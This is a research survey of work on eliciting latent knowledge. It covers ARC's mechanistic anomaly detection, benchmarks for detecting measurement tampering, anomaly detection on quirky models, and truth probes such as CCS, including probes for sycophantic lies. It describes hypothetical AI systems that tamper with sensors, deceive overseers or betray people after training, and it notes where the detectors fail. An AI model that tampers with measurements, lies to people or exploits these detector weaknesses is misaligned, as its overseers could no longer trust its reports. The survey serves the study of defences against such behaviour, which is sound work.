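In 2021, the favourite idea of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was also its vaguest: to examine why a reporter's answers fit together. In November 2022, Christiano asked the same question about the predictor in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. He proposed finding the usual reason why the predictor forecasts an intact diamond, instead of translating its concepts into human ones. Whenever the predictor makes that forecast for a new plan, developers would test whether the usual reason still explains it. He called this approach mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC had moved almost all of its research to it over the previous year.

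### How it would work on the vault

1. People collect trusted scenes, in which the camera shows the diamond and the diamond really is there.
2. An algorithm finds an explanation, called $\pi$, of why the predictor so often forecasts a diamond in these scenes.
3. The predictor forecasts a diamond for a new plan, and the algorithm checks whether $\pi$ accounts for this forecast too.
4. If it doesn't, the vault rejects the plan.

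There is a lot to explain in step 2. A picture of a diamond is a particular pattern of millions of pixels. The views from several cameras agree with each other, and the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next.

If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that stays the same over time. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the forecast footage stays the same but the arrangement of atoms changes, and the picture matches only because the robber built the fake to look like the diamond. If he tampers with the camera instead, no light from those atoms reaches it. Christiano argues that even an atom-for-atom replica would fail the test, because atoms normally stay in place when small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to end in the same arrangement.

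Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. Here the input may look perfectly normal, and what matters is how the model processes it. Let $f(x)$ measure how strongly the predictor forecasts a safe diamond in scene $x$, and let $\mathbb{E}[f]$ be its average over the trusted scenes. For a new scene $x^*$, the method asks how much of

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the mechanisms that make $f$ vary among the trusted scenes.

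This avoids the hardest part of ELK as Christiano and his co-authors posed it, which is finding the map from the predictor's concepts to human ones. The predictor doesn't need a node for "diamond", and people don't even have to understand $\pi$. The method also never trains a reporter on human answers, so it can't produce a human simulator in the way they originally described.

The tradeoff is that an alarm shows only that a forecast came about in an unfamiliar way. It doesn't show whether a robber took the diamond, where it is now, or whether anything bad happened at all. The method also needs trusted scenes that are almost free of tampering, and a way to explain what a large network does, which nobody had.

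### What a reason would have to be

The predictor's training on a world where diamonds stay put is a true explanation of its forecasts, but an unhelpful one because it applies equally to all of them. Christiano wanted an explanation that starts from the network's parameters and inputs and shows how the calculation produces the pattern. He didn't expect anyone to prove that a large network keeps a simulated diamond in place, so he needed something weaker than a proof.

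*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a common habit in mathematics and physics. People treat two quantities as independent when they have no reason to think they are connected, and correct the resulting estimate if someone points out a connection. This kind of reasoning is a heuristic argument, and later arguments can overturn it.

For example, suppose a camera and a pressure plate both monitor the diamond, and the predictor forecasts a good reading from each in 90% of scenes (the numbers are invented). If the readings were independent, both would be good in $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ of scenes, but the predictor forecasts that both will be good in 90%. The nine-point difference needs an explanation. For instance, the predictor might compute both readings from one internal quantity that corresponds to whether the diamond is there. Running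 the predictor on more scenes would confirm the 90% but wouldn't explain it.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu use the term heuristic estimator for a procedure that produces an estimate from a set of such arguments. Their main open problem is whether any estimator can accept the sound arguments without accepting spurious ones.

Even with a good explanation, developers would have to decide which parts of it are acceptable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a locked door accounts for 60% of the trusted forecasts of a safe diamond, a gate for 39.4%, a trapdoor for 0.5% and tampering for 0.1%. Tampering can be on the list even if it happens in no trusted scene, because the predictor may give it a small probability. The developers can't tell which of the four is tampering. They know only that the bad reasons together account for less than some small share $\varepsilon$, say 1%.

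Christiano's test raises an alarm if any set of reasons that accounts for at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the trusted forecasts fails to account for the new one. The door and the gate together account for 99.4% of the trusted forecasts but don't explain a forecast that depends on tampering, so that forecast triggers an alarm. A forecast that depends on the gate passes because every set that reaches 99% includes the gate.

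The trapdoor also triggers an alarm, although it is harmless. With $\varepsilon = 0.2\%$ it would not, because the door and the gate would no longer be enough without the trapdoor. But $\varepsilon$ has to stay above the true share of bad reasons, so a lower value requires cleaner data.

A real network won't come with a list of four separate reasons. Christiano thought that finding explanations might be the hardest step and had a good chance of proving impossible. He was still hopeful, partly because ELK would then be a purely algorithmic problem, which he would have counted as progress. He also encouraged experiments, because the models of 2022 already posed hard problems in anomaly detection, though not yet hard cases of ELK.

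### The measurement tampering benchmark (2023)

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four test tasks built at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In each task, a language model reads a text and predicts several yes-or-no measurements of an outcome. The measurements always match the truth in the trusted examples, but in the untrusted examples they are sometimes all positive even though the outcome didn't happen. Roger and colleagues call these cases fake positives. A detector has to tell them from real positives without being told whether the outcome happened in any untrusted example.

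They scored detectors by AUROC, which here is the chance that a random real positive gets a higher score than a random fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0.

| Task | Measurements | Truth | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Three properties that a Python program prints | Whether the vault still holds the diamond | 25,000 in each of 8 versions |
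| Generated stories | What an auditor would find in three checks | Whether an AI made its target profit | 3,825 |
| Text properties | Three features of a rewritten text | Whether the text met a certain condition | 5,313 |
| Function correctness | Whether a function passes each test | Whether the function is right | 113,560 |

The vault in the first task is a Python list that initially contains a "Diamond" object. One piece of code acts as the protector and another as the robber, and the program then prints the highest shine and hardness among the vault's objects, along with a description of its contents. In one fake positive, the robber removes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard, and the protector has rewritten the functions that report the shine and the description, so all three measurements indicate a diamond.

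The best method overall used the fact that tampering sometimes fails. If one measurement indicates a diamond and another doesn't, something has probably interfered. Roger and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to separate these inconsistent examples from the trusted ones. They hoped it would also recognise tampering that had corrupted every measurement. The probe scored 0.93 on the vault task, and another probe, trained to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, scored 0.91.

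A third method, exclusion fine-tuning, was closer to Christiano's idea. It assumes that the model computes whether the diamond is there and then uses the result to predict every measurement. Training leaves out some of the untrusted examples to try to keep that shared path and remove the paths that go through tampering. The method scored 0.89, but a simpler version without the part meant to isolate the shared path scored 0.90, so the score is poor evidence that the method works for the intended reason.

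Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how close the best methods came to a probe trained on the true answers in the vault task, describing the gap as small in one passage and large in another. The other tasks were harder. On the stories and the text properties, the probe for failed tampering beat simple baselines but fell well short of a probe trained on the true answers. On function correctness, no method beat the baselines.

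In a variant of the stories task that came close to the original problem, Roger and colleagues added a passage to each story that revealed whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. Their best method then stopped working. They think the probe may have learned to detect whether the overseer would notice tampering rather than whether it took place, which is the same confusion that produces a human simulator. Training a whole model on the same distinction worked much better than training a probe on a model that already predicted the measurements, and some versions scored 0.90 to 0.95. The result is encouraging, but it depends on a training choice that nobody knew how to make in advance.

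The tasks were also easy. GPT-4 supplied the true answers for the stories, and Roger and colleagues acknowledge that simply asking a model trained to follow instructions would solve at least some of the tasks. They preferred small models (350 million to 7 billion parameters) trained to predict measurements because these resemble a future system whose knowledge doesn't come from imitating people.

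The benchmark did not test the detectors against a search for ways around them. On the vault task, the best probe missed 3.8% of the fake positives at a cutoff meant to miss 5%, and a search for the best-looking plan could easily select one that the probe missed.

Roger and colleagues still considered tampering the most promising special case of ELK. They thought detecting it would be enough to answer plain questions in nearly all ordinary cases where people can build measurements that are reliable unless tampered with. That condition excludes a lot, including their own example of alignment research, where people may recognise good work only after someone has found a full solution.

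### Detectors on "quirky" models (2025)

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested a wider range of detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They used quirky models, which are trained to answer correctly when the prompt contains one character's name and to follow a faulty rule when it contains another's. Mallen and colleagues, who introduced these models in 2024, had flagged the faulty answers with an AUROC of 0.95. However, each character always had the same name, so a detector could succeed just by noticing an unfamiliar name.

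Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for the reliable character and 16 for the unreliable one. The detectors learned from the easiest quarter of the questions, with only four of the reliable names. The test used the hardest quarter, with twelve new names of each kind. With more names, a standard detector improved on only one task and did much worse on many.

That standard detector measures how far a model's activations $a$ lie from their average $\mu$ on trusted questions, relative to how much they usually vary:

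$$d(a) = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. The Mahalanobis distance uses it to give a shift of a given size more weight in directions where the activations vary little. Other detectors estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the answer, or looked for internal features that had never been active on a trusted question.

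The table shows the average AUROC across detectors for four of the tasks, with the best score in brackets.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| Squaring | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.97 (1.00) |
| City populations | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

Detection was excellent in arithmetic. Elsewhere it depended on the model, and no detector worked across all models and tasks. The most worrying result in the table is for Llama on the population task, because Llama had learned the faulty rule and the detectors still did no better than chance on average. That task was also flawed, because the reliable character's correct answers were all "true" for the easy questions and all "false" for the hard ones. The sentiment task had no shift that severe between easy and hard questions, but detection was still poor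 for both models.

Detectors did better when they could study the unlabelled test questions as well as the trusted ones. The best of these averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama, compared with 0.85 and 0.76 for the best that saw only trusted questions. A developer who can collect anomalies over time and improve the detector is in an easier position than one who has to catch the first catastrophic action.

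Using a different detector often made little difference. The Mahalanobis detector's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a detector that compares each case with its nearest neighbours, and 0.99 with those of a detector that counts new internal features. Johnston and colleagues conclude that most detectors based on activations draw the same distinctions. Detectors based on each part's contribution to the answer were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds didn't improve the results.

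These experiments test only a rough version of Christiano's proposal. Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the model's internal state is, but doesn't explain why the model gave an answer. The experiments treat an unusual state as a sign of an unusual reason, though hard questions or new topics can also cause one. The failures don't refute the idea of checking a forecast against an explanation, because nobody had an explanation to check against. The successes in arithmetic don't support it much either, since the two ways of answering happened to produce clearly separate activations.

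### Can a detector tell a new defence from a new trick?

Christiano had already seen that the method might flag legitimate defences as well as tampering. If nobody attempts a robbery in the trusted scenes, and the AI later stops a real robber with a clever new defence, the diamond stays on camera for an unusual reason. The method would then treat the defence as being as suspicious as tampering.

Christiano's suggested remedy uses the camera and the pressure plate together. When the AI stops a robber, both readings are good because the diamond is safe, just as on a quiet night. But if a robber tampers with both sensors, nothing about the diamond connects the readings. The test would look for the earliest point where the causes of the two readings meet, and check whether their agreement still comes from there. A new defence acts before that point, so it passes. He thought this plausible for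 simple kinds of explanation but set it aside until ARC had a better idea of what explanations would be like.

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubted that any method could separate usual reasons from unusual ones. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), he imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to grab the diamond. The AI shoots them down with its own swarm, and the diamond falls back into place. He found it hard to believe that a method could treat this as the usual reason and still flag a tampered camera. His former colleagues agreed that such outlandish cases would cause false alarms, but Matolcsi expected false alarms all the time, even when a robber merely used a different type of drill. He added that the disagreement might not mean much, since nobody had a working algorithm to test for false alarms.

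By then ARC had another proposal, which relies on tampering being fragile. Developers delete half of the AI's actions and predict the result. If the AI was defending the diamond honestly, the cameras may show an empty pedestal, but they will all show the same thing. If it was tampering, one camera may show the diamond and another may not. Roger and colleagues had also used such inconsistencies as a clue, but here developers produce the failed tampering attempts on purpose.

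Matolcsi liked the idea but raised several problems:

- There are exponentially many sets of actions to delete. He thought an efficient search could probably deal with this.
- The AI might hire people to tamper with the cameras, or build another AI to do it. Deleting half of the hiring would probably make the whole scheme succeed or fail, without any contradiction between cameras.
- The robber might be the one tampering. If the AI defends every camera and developers delete half of its defences, the cameras will disagree, and the honest AI will look guilty.

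ARC acknowledged the last problem and had no solution. For the hired helpers, ARC hoped to delete parts of the explanation, such as "the hired people will tamper with this camera", instead of parts of the plan. Matolcsi never understood how that would work. An honest defence also depends on facts such as gravity staying constant, and he did not know whether deleting gravity from the explanation would make the cameras disagree.

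He also questioned a second use that Christiano had proposed, catching a model that behaves well in training only so that it can betray people later. Christiano hoped that the betrayal would involve a different mechanism from the earlier good behaviour. But such a model may always do whatever serves its long-term aims, in which case it betrays people for its usual reason. Under a narrower definition of "reason", the betrayal might count as unusual, but so might many harmless actions.

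False alarms matter less in this second use because, as Christiano pointed out, developers could apply closer oversight to every unfamiliar situation. That works only if people can judge the flagged cases, and they often can't in the vault.

Matolcsi was just as pessimistic about an easier version that ARC studied. Developers have a slow model they trust and a fast one they don't, and they want to detect, without running the slow one, when the two would disagree. An anomaly is then clearly defined as a disagreement between the models. But if the fast model is a strong chess network and the slow one searches every possible continuation of the game, they often choose the same move, yet he couldn't imagine matching the network's activations to parts of that search.

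### From anomalies to estimates (2024 to 2026)

ARC also wanted to use explanations to estimate how often a model would do something too rare to show up in tests. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by FAR.AI, methods that look inside a model beat simple sampling at this task, and the team then moved on to theory about simpler networks. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes how the center reorganised its research in 2025 around the more concrete goal of learning more about a network's outputs from its parameters than one could by running it on random inputs.

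Michael Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, explains the goal in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. The undated post is probably from 2026, since it looks back on about a year of work with a principle that the center introduced in 2025. Winer speaks for himself rather than for the center. He writes that much of what the center now considers central is missing from both Matolcsi's posts and the center's October 2024 overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*.

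One of his examples, from number theory, is to estimate the average value of the numbers up to $2^{30}$ (about a billion), where a number has the value $+1$ if it has an even number of prime factors and $-1$ if it has an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and the values add up to 40 (an invented result). Sampling assumes that the unchecked numbers are like the checked ones, so it gives an estimate of $40/1{,}000 = 0.04$. The kind of estimate ARC wants starts by presuming that the values average zero and are unrelated to each other. The checked values then don't change the estimate for the unchecked numbers, which stays at zero, so the estimated average is $40/2^{30}$, or almost exactly zero.

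Samples are also hard to trust for a model that may have learned to look good in tests, since it could behave differently on other inputs. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any network design, some method of this kind does at least as well as sampling on average over random parameters. Winer reports that ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling for a simple type of network with random inputs. The algorithm calculates each layer's statistics from those of the layer before.

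Trained networks are much harder to analyze than random ones, because gradient descent gives them structure that random ones lack. Winer admits that the center doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial example of how to use this structure. It plans to watch training and record the structure as it forms, since the structure could in principle be impossible to find efficiently from the finished parameters alone.

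Even a perfect estimator would need a defined quantity to estimate. In the vault example, it could estimate how often the predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond. To estimate how often the diamond is really there, it would need a precise definition of that event in terms of the predictor's calculations, and ELK was hard because no such definition was available. Winer thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is choosing what to align a model to.

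Mechanistic anomaly detection was meant to work without the missing definition by referring instead to the usual cause of good-looking results. Winer lists it as an optional ingredient. He thinks it would fix both deceptive behaviour and reward gaming if it worked, but writes that nobody has stated it as "a mathematically well-defined conjecture", let alone found serious evidence for it. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but the idea is "mostly on the back burner" while the center tries to understand why models achieve a low loss at all.

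## Reading answers from activations with probes (2022 to 2026)

While the Alignment Research Center looked for explanations, other researchers tried to read answers directly from the activations of existing language models. Their usual tool is the linear probe, one of the simplest possible reporters.

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of activations for each token at every layer. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, take the list $h$ at the last token of a statement, where the model can draw on every earlier word. They subtract the average list $\mu$ and compute

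$$p = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h-\mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probe is $w$, a list of weights, one for each activation. Training adjusts the weights until $p$ is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. In an invented example with only two activations, the activations after subtraction are 2 and −1, and the weights are 0.5 and −1. The weighted sum is $1 + 1 = 2$, so $p \approx 0.88$. We can also picture $w$ as an arrow in the space of possible activations. Researchers call it a truth direction if moving along it correlates with a statement being true.

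A probe this small can't model how people reason, so it can't itself simulate a human drawing conclusions from the footage. It can still read the result of a simulation that the predictor has already run. Language models are trained to predict what people write, which favors computing what people would say about a claim, and one direction in the activations might encode the result. Christiano and colleagues considered this kind of reuse a side issue for reporters in general, but it is the main danger for a linear probe.

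A probe also can't take a question as input. To test a claim, someone has to write it into the model's input and let the model process it. This works for a language model, but not for a vault predictor that takes only footage and actions.

### A search without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a truth direction without any labels, so that no human mistakes could get in through them. They relied on the fact that true answers have to fit together. If "yes" is the right answer to a question, "no" is the wrong one, and they expected few other features of a language model to behave like this. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps:

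1. Write out each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no".
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and do the same for the "no" versions. Otherwise the probe could succeed just by detecting which word comes last.
4. Train a probe $p$ to minimise the average over all questions of

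$$\big[p(\text{yes}) - (1 - p(\text{no}))\big]^2 + \min\big(p(\text{yes}),\, p(\text{no})\big)^2.$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second penalises a probe that hedges. Take the question "Are cats mammals?" and some invented outputs:

| $p(\text{yes})$ | $p(\text{no})$ | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
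| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The objective needs both terms because each term alone has a useless solution, as the second and third rows show. The answer for the first row is the average of 0.80 and $1 - 0.30 = 0.70$, which is 0.75 and counts as "yes".

The last two rows have the same loss, although one means that cats are mammals and the other that they aren't. The search can divide the answers into two groups but doesn't show which group is true. Burns and colleagues took whichever assignment scored better on the test questions, so no probe could score below 50%. They also described a way to identify the true group without labels, using statements joined by "and".

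"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" (2022) tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models, all small by later standards, using ten sets of questions on subjects such as film reviews, short stories and common sense. The averages exclude one model because it had been trained on most of these questions. CCS answered 71.2% correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. A probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. The accuracy of CCS also varied less with the wording of the question than the accuracy of the models' own answers did.

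The result closest to ELK, in which a model appeared to hold the right answer while giving the wrong one, came from a prompt that began with several wrongly answered questions to encourage more wrong answers. The prompt hardly affected most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Burns and colleagues noticed that a prefix of correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the prefix may simply have confused the model by being unusual.

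The experiments showed that a model's activations can contain a better answer than its output. They couldn't show whether the probe had found the truth or what a sensible person would say, because people know the answers to all of these questions, so the two coincide. Burns and colleagues presented their work as an empirical approach to current models, in contrast to ARC's worst-case problem, and they didn't test a case where a model actively lied.

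### What else is consistent?

A year later, researchers at Google DeepMind proved that the objective places almost no restriction on what the probe finds. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, start with any feature that divides questions into two groups, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Call it $h$, with the value 1 for even and 0 for odd. Now let

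$$p(\text{yes}) = h, \qquad p(\text{no}) = 1 - h.$$

The two probabilities add up to one, so the first term is zero. One of the probabilities is always zero, so the second term is zero too. A probe that counts letters therefore has a perfect score.

Their second theorem shows that any probe, including an imperfect one, can be changed to give any other set of answers with exactly the same loss, once a small correction removes the objective's slight preference for low probabilities. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the desired one, the change replaces each of its probabilities with one minus that probability.

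The theorems show that such probes exist but don't show that training finds them. A linear probe may be unable to count letters, and truth might be the easiest feature for training to find. So Farquhar and colleagues added other features to the data to see which one training would find. They used film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and trained each kind of probe from 50 random starting points.

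They first added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. CCS then did no better than chance at telling good reviews from bad ones, but many of its probes could tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

Next they replaced the stray words with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and included her opinion that the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. A probe trained on correct labels still worked well, so the model's activations also contained the right answer, though less prominently than Alice's.

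Farquhar and colleagues point out that these probes may not have represented Alice's beliefs. Each prompt contained "positive" or "negative" twice, once for Alice's opinion and once for the proposed answer, and a probe could succeed by checking whether the two words matched. That explanation doesn't apply to a further experiment, in which the model had to sort texts by topic and Alice gave no opinion on the text being sorted. The examples in the prompt showed her answering correctly except about companies, where she always gave the wrong answer because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points, predicted the wrong answer she would have given about companies and were accurate on the other topics. Simpler methods mostly gave the correct topic, so this result is weaker than the one with explicit opinions.

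Those simpler methods also cast doubt on whether CCS worked because of its consistency requirement. One of them, principal component analysis, finds the direction in which the differences between the "yes" and "no" activations vary most, without using consistency. It scored 70.1% in the original experiments, only about one point less than CCS, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods tend to give the same answers. Most of the success seems to come from comparing the "yes" and "no" versions of a question, which differ little except in whether they are true.

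The human simulator passes the consistency test as easily as Alice does. In the small Bayes net from earlier, a viewer who sees a photograph of the diamond is 99.99% sure that the diamond is there. If one direction in the predictor encodes the viewer's conclusion and another encodes the predictor's own, their outputs after a hidden theft might be:

| | "Yes, it is there" | "No, it is gone" | CCS loss |
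|---|---|---|---|
| What a viewer would conclude | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |
| What the predictor has worked out | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.00000001 |

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) note in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that, for any property $P$ of a statement $x$, the probability that $x$ is true and has the property, plus the probability that $x$ is false or lacks it, is one. "True and commonly believed" therefore passes the consistency test, and so can "believed by most people". Checking every law of probability would rule out some of these properties, but many would remain. ARC's 2021 consistency penalty had the same weakness, but it at least required a bad reporter to do the computation needed to make its answers consistent, whereas a probe can pick up a consistent set of someone else's beliefs that the model has already computed.

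According to Farquhar and colleagues, Burns had replied to this kind of worry in 2022 by suggesting that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so people could list them and identify the model's own knowledge. Farquhar's group disagreed because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these viewpoints gives a consistent set of answers. If there were only two or three candidates, a few questions on which their answers differ would help a great deal in identifying the model's knowledge, provided that people could answer at least one of them, but the questions that matter most in ELK are those that people can't answer.

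*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed a fix that sorts the pairs into clusters and subtracts each cluster's own average. This removes the effect of a distraction like "Banana" along with that of the final "yes" or "no". It can help when the distraction divides the data into clear groups, but it offers no obvious protection against a feature that resembles truth as closely as human opinion does.

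### Probes that reverse on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested probes trained with labels. They rebuilt a method that Azaria and Mitchell had published earlier in 2023. It trains a small network on true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions, then tests it on a subject left out of training. On LLaMA 30B, the rebuilt probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements about scientific facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann inserted "not" into statements of this kind, so that "the earth orbits the sun" became "the earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%.

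That is worse than guessing, so the probes were detecting something systematic that stays the same when the word "not" reverses a statement's truth. One possibility is how strongly the earth, the sun and orbiting are associated. Adding the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised the score only to between 53% and 60%.

CCS did badly on the same statements, even though a sentence and its negation are the clearest example of the contrasting pairs it uses. Its accuracy ranged from 50%, the lowest possible score, to 57%, but its loss was close to zero. At one layer, the average output was 0.990 for plain sentences and 0.012 for negated ones, so the probes had mostly learned to detect negation. Subtracting each group's average activation should have hidden this difference but didn't.

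Levinstein and Herrmann also expect labelled probes to have the same problem as the baseline method in the vault example. People can label only statements whose truth they know, so a probe may learn "true and easy to verify online" or "accepted by scientists" instead of "true".

### Language models that give Bob the wrong answer

To test whether a probe can recover the right answer when a model gives a wrong one, researchers need a model whose activations still contain the right answer. Mallen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, made such models by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In these original quirky models, Alice is the reliable character and Bob is the unreliable one. The suite includes 96 models and 12 sets of questions.

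Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts, tested them on Bob's, and measured how much of the gap between the two contexts a probe recovers. Suppose the model's own output separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.95 for Alice and 0.35 for Bob (invented numbers). The gap is 0.60, so a probe that scores 0.65 on Bob's prompts has recovered half of it.

The best probe recovered 89%, which would be a score of about 0.88 in this example. It was an ordinary labelled probe that read the activations for both versions of each question. When trained only on easy questions and tested on harder ones, it recovered 75%. Probes worked particularly well on the middle layers, which suggests that the models first compute something close to the right answer and apply Bob's error later. The anomaly detector with an AUROC of 0.95, which prompted Johnston and colleagues' harder test,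 used these same models.

CCS recovered 54% of the gap, but only 15% when it trained on all the data, including Bob's prompts. With both characters present, the answers that each prompt's character would give also form a consistent set, and CCS may have found that set instead.

These results are encouraging. The probe gave mostly right answers when the model's output was wrong, even on harder questions, although its training included no wrong outputs. If the activations had contained only what the model was about to output, the probe would have reproduced Bob's errors.

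Probes may recover the truth more easily when the error is planted than when it comes from a human simulator. The model could do many of these tasks before it was taught about Bob, and brief fine-tuning may just add a step that corrupts an answer the model has already computed. A single word also triggers the planted error. A human simulator would develop alongside the reporter during training and run all the time, and no word in the input would mark the cases where it goes wrong.

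A more basic difference is that the labels in the vault come from people who make mistakes on exactly the cases that matter, while the labels in the quirky models come from Alice, who is right about everything, including the hard questions. A probe that reads "what Alice would say" therefore gets the same score as one that reads "what is true". To imitate the original problem, Alice would have to be right about the training questions and wrong about the harder ones, while the model knew better than she did. The 75% shows that probes can generalize from easy questions to hard ones, but it doesn't show whether they read what is true or what Alice would say.

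### Is there one direction for truth?

Since 2023, researchers have disputed how well a truth direction found with one set of statements works on others. Marks and Tegmark reported that year that language models have linear truth directions that transfer between subjects. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared some of their results with those of a classifier that uses only the words of a statement. When trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another and tested on Spanish-to-English translations, the classifier scored 0.49, about chance. The published probes for models with 13 and 70 billion parameters both scored 0.97. The wording can't explain the probes' scores, so the activations must contain something that true comparisons and true translations share.

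Probes trained only on "larger than" statements also transferred badly to "smaller than" ones, scoring 0.07 for the smaller model and 0.55 for the larger. The smaller model's probe was almost perfectly backwards, much like the probes that failed on "not". Training on both kinds of comparison avoids this problem because "larger" then no longer goes together with "true".

Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation for such reversals in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found two directions in the activations. One separates true statements from false ones in the same way whether or not the sentence contains "not", while the other separates them in the opposite way when the sentence is negated. A probe trained only on plain sentences can mix the two directions. Bürger and colleagues separated them and classified simple statements with 94% accuracy and more realistic lies with 95%.

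Poulis and colleagues then looked at every layer. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on similar sentences but had an AUROC of about zero on negated ones. From the middle layers on, it did well on both. The direction that reverses under negation is much stronger than the general direction at layer 7, the two are equally strong at layer 12, and the general direction is stronger after that. So the model seems to compute the truth of a negated sentence gradually across layers, and a probe on too early a layer finds only the inputs to that computation.

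This is a convincing account of that model, but it doesn't explain the original failure. Levinstein and Herrmann had probed three of the last nine layers of a 60-layer model, where the general direction should have been well established. Their model was older, and their probes were small networks with several layers, which can fit more complicated patterns than a linear probe.

Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions are reliable mainly when the model has to recall a fact. For claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names, or sums with several operations, the directions appeared only in later layers, and probes trained on simple facts transferred much less well. This is a problem for the vault example, because the predictor reaches "the robber has the diamond" through a long calculation.

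Other changes harm probes surprisingly little. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that medical truth probes mostly still worked when the language changed between technical and everyday, but failed on negation and on questions from a different collection.

The probe failure most relevant to ELK is in detecting when a model tells people what they already believe. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared five kinds of truth: by definition, about the world, in logic, in fiction and in ethics. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the other four. They then asked the model science and mathematics questions twice, the second time with a biography of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. They counted a switch to the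 user's answer as a sycophantic lie. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth could barely detect these lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

Some of these switches may be honest, since a model that is unsure of its answer has a reason to change it when someone with a doctorate in mathematics gives a different one. A truth probe should not flag the new answer in that case. But a probe trained on the sycophancy examples themselves scored above 0.95, so the model does distinguish these cases somehow.

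A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together also did well on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists alongside many narrower ones, and that a probe trained on one subject finds a mixture of them. They could predict almost exactly how well a probe would transfer by measuring the angle between directions, provided they gave more weight to directions in which the activations vary.

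This helps a developer who can collect labelled examples of every kind of lie, but the owner of the vault can't collect them. The model may also not use the general direction. When Ying and colleagues pushed the activations along it, the model's answers got slightly worse, while pushing along the narrower directions improved them. By the signs that Christiano and colleagues list, that would count against calling the general direction knowledge.

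Training a model to be an assistant seems to widen the gap between how it represents sycophantic lies and how it represents other falsehoods. In two Llama models, probes trained on four of the ordinary kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 before that training, and 0.62 and 0.59 after it. If training that wasn't designed to hide anything from a probe can have this effect, a developer can't assume that a probe will keep working on later versions of the model.

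### Lies that come from training

By 2026, researchers were testing probes less on lists of facts and more on models that lie. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the negation failures as a reason to prioritize performance on new kinds of data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) scores each lie probe on kinds of lies absent from its training data.

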